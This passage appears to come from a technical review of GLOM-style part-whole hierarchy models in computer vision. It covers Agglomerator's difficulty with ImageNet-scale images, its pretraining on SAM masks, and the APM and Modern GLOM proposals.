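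Larger photographs remain difficult. *FedPartWhole* (2024) reports that Agglomerator fails on images like those in ImageNet unless it first learns from another pretrained model. *Distilling Part Whole Hierarchical Knowledge from a Huge Pretrained Class Agnostic* (2023) used SAM, a large network that outlines objects, to supply masks of wholes, parts and smaller parts. Pretraining Agglomerator on these masks raised its accuracy on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, from 58.6% to 91.2%. GLOM can evidently use a part-whole hierarchy that another network has found, but has much more trouble finding one itself.

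APM also grew out of GLOM, which makes it the closest relative of capsule networks among models with a result on ImageNet-C. It has no capsules or routing, and its training target is CLIP's description of the whole image. In *Modern GLOM* (2026), the same two researchers, Modi and Rawat, acknowledge that the earlier work did not address part-whole hierarchies. They write that a working GLOM has remained "elusive", and that APM's internal vectors collapsed towards one another when they trained it on ordinary labelled images.

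They now propose storing the relation between a part and a whole as the angle between two vectors, which can both rotate as long as that angle stays the same. They show a face divided into five levels of parts, but leave accuracy measurements to a later paper.
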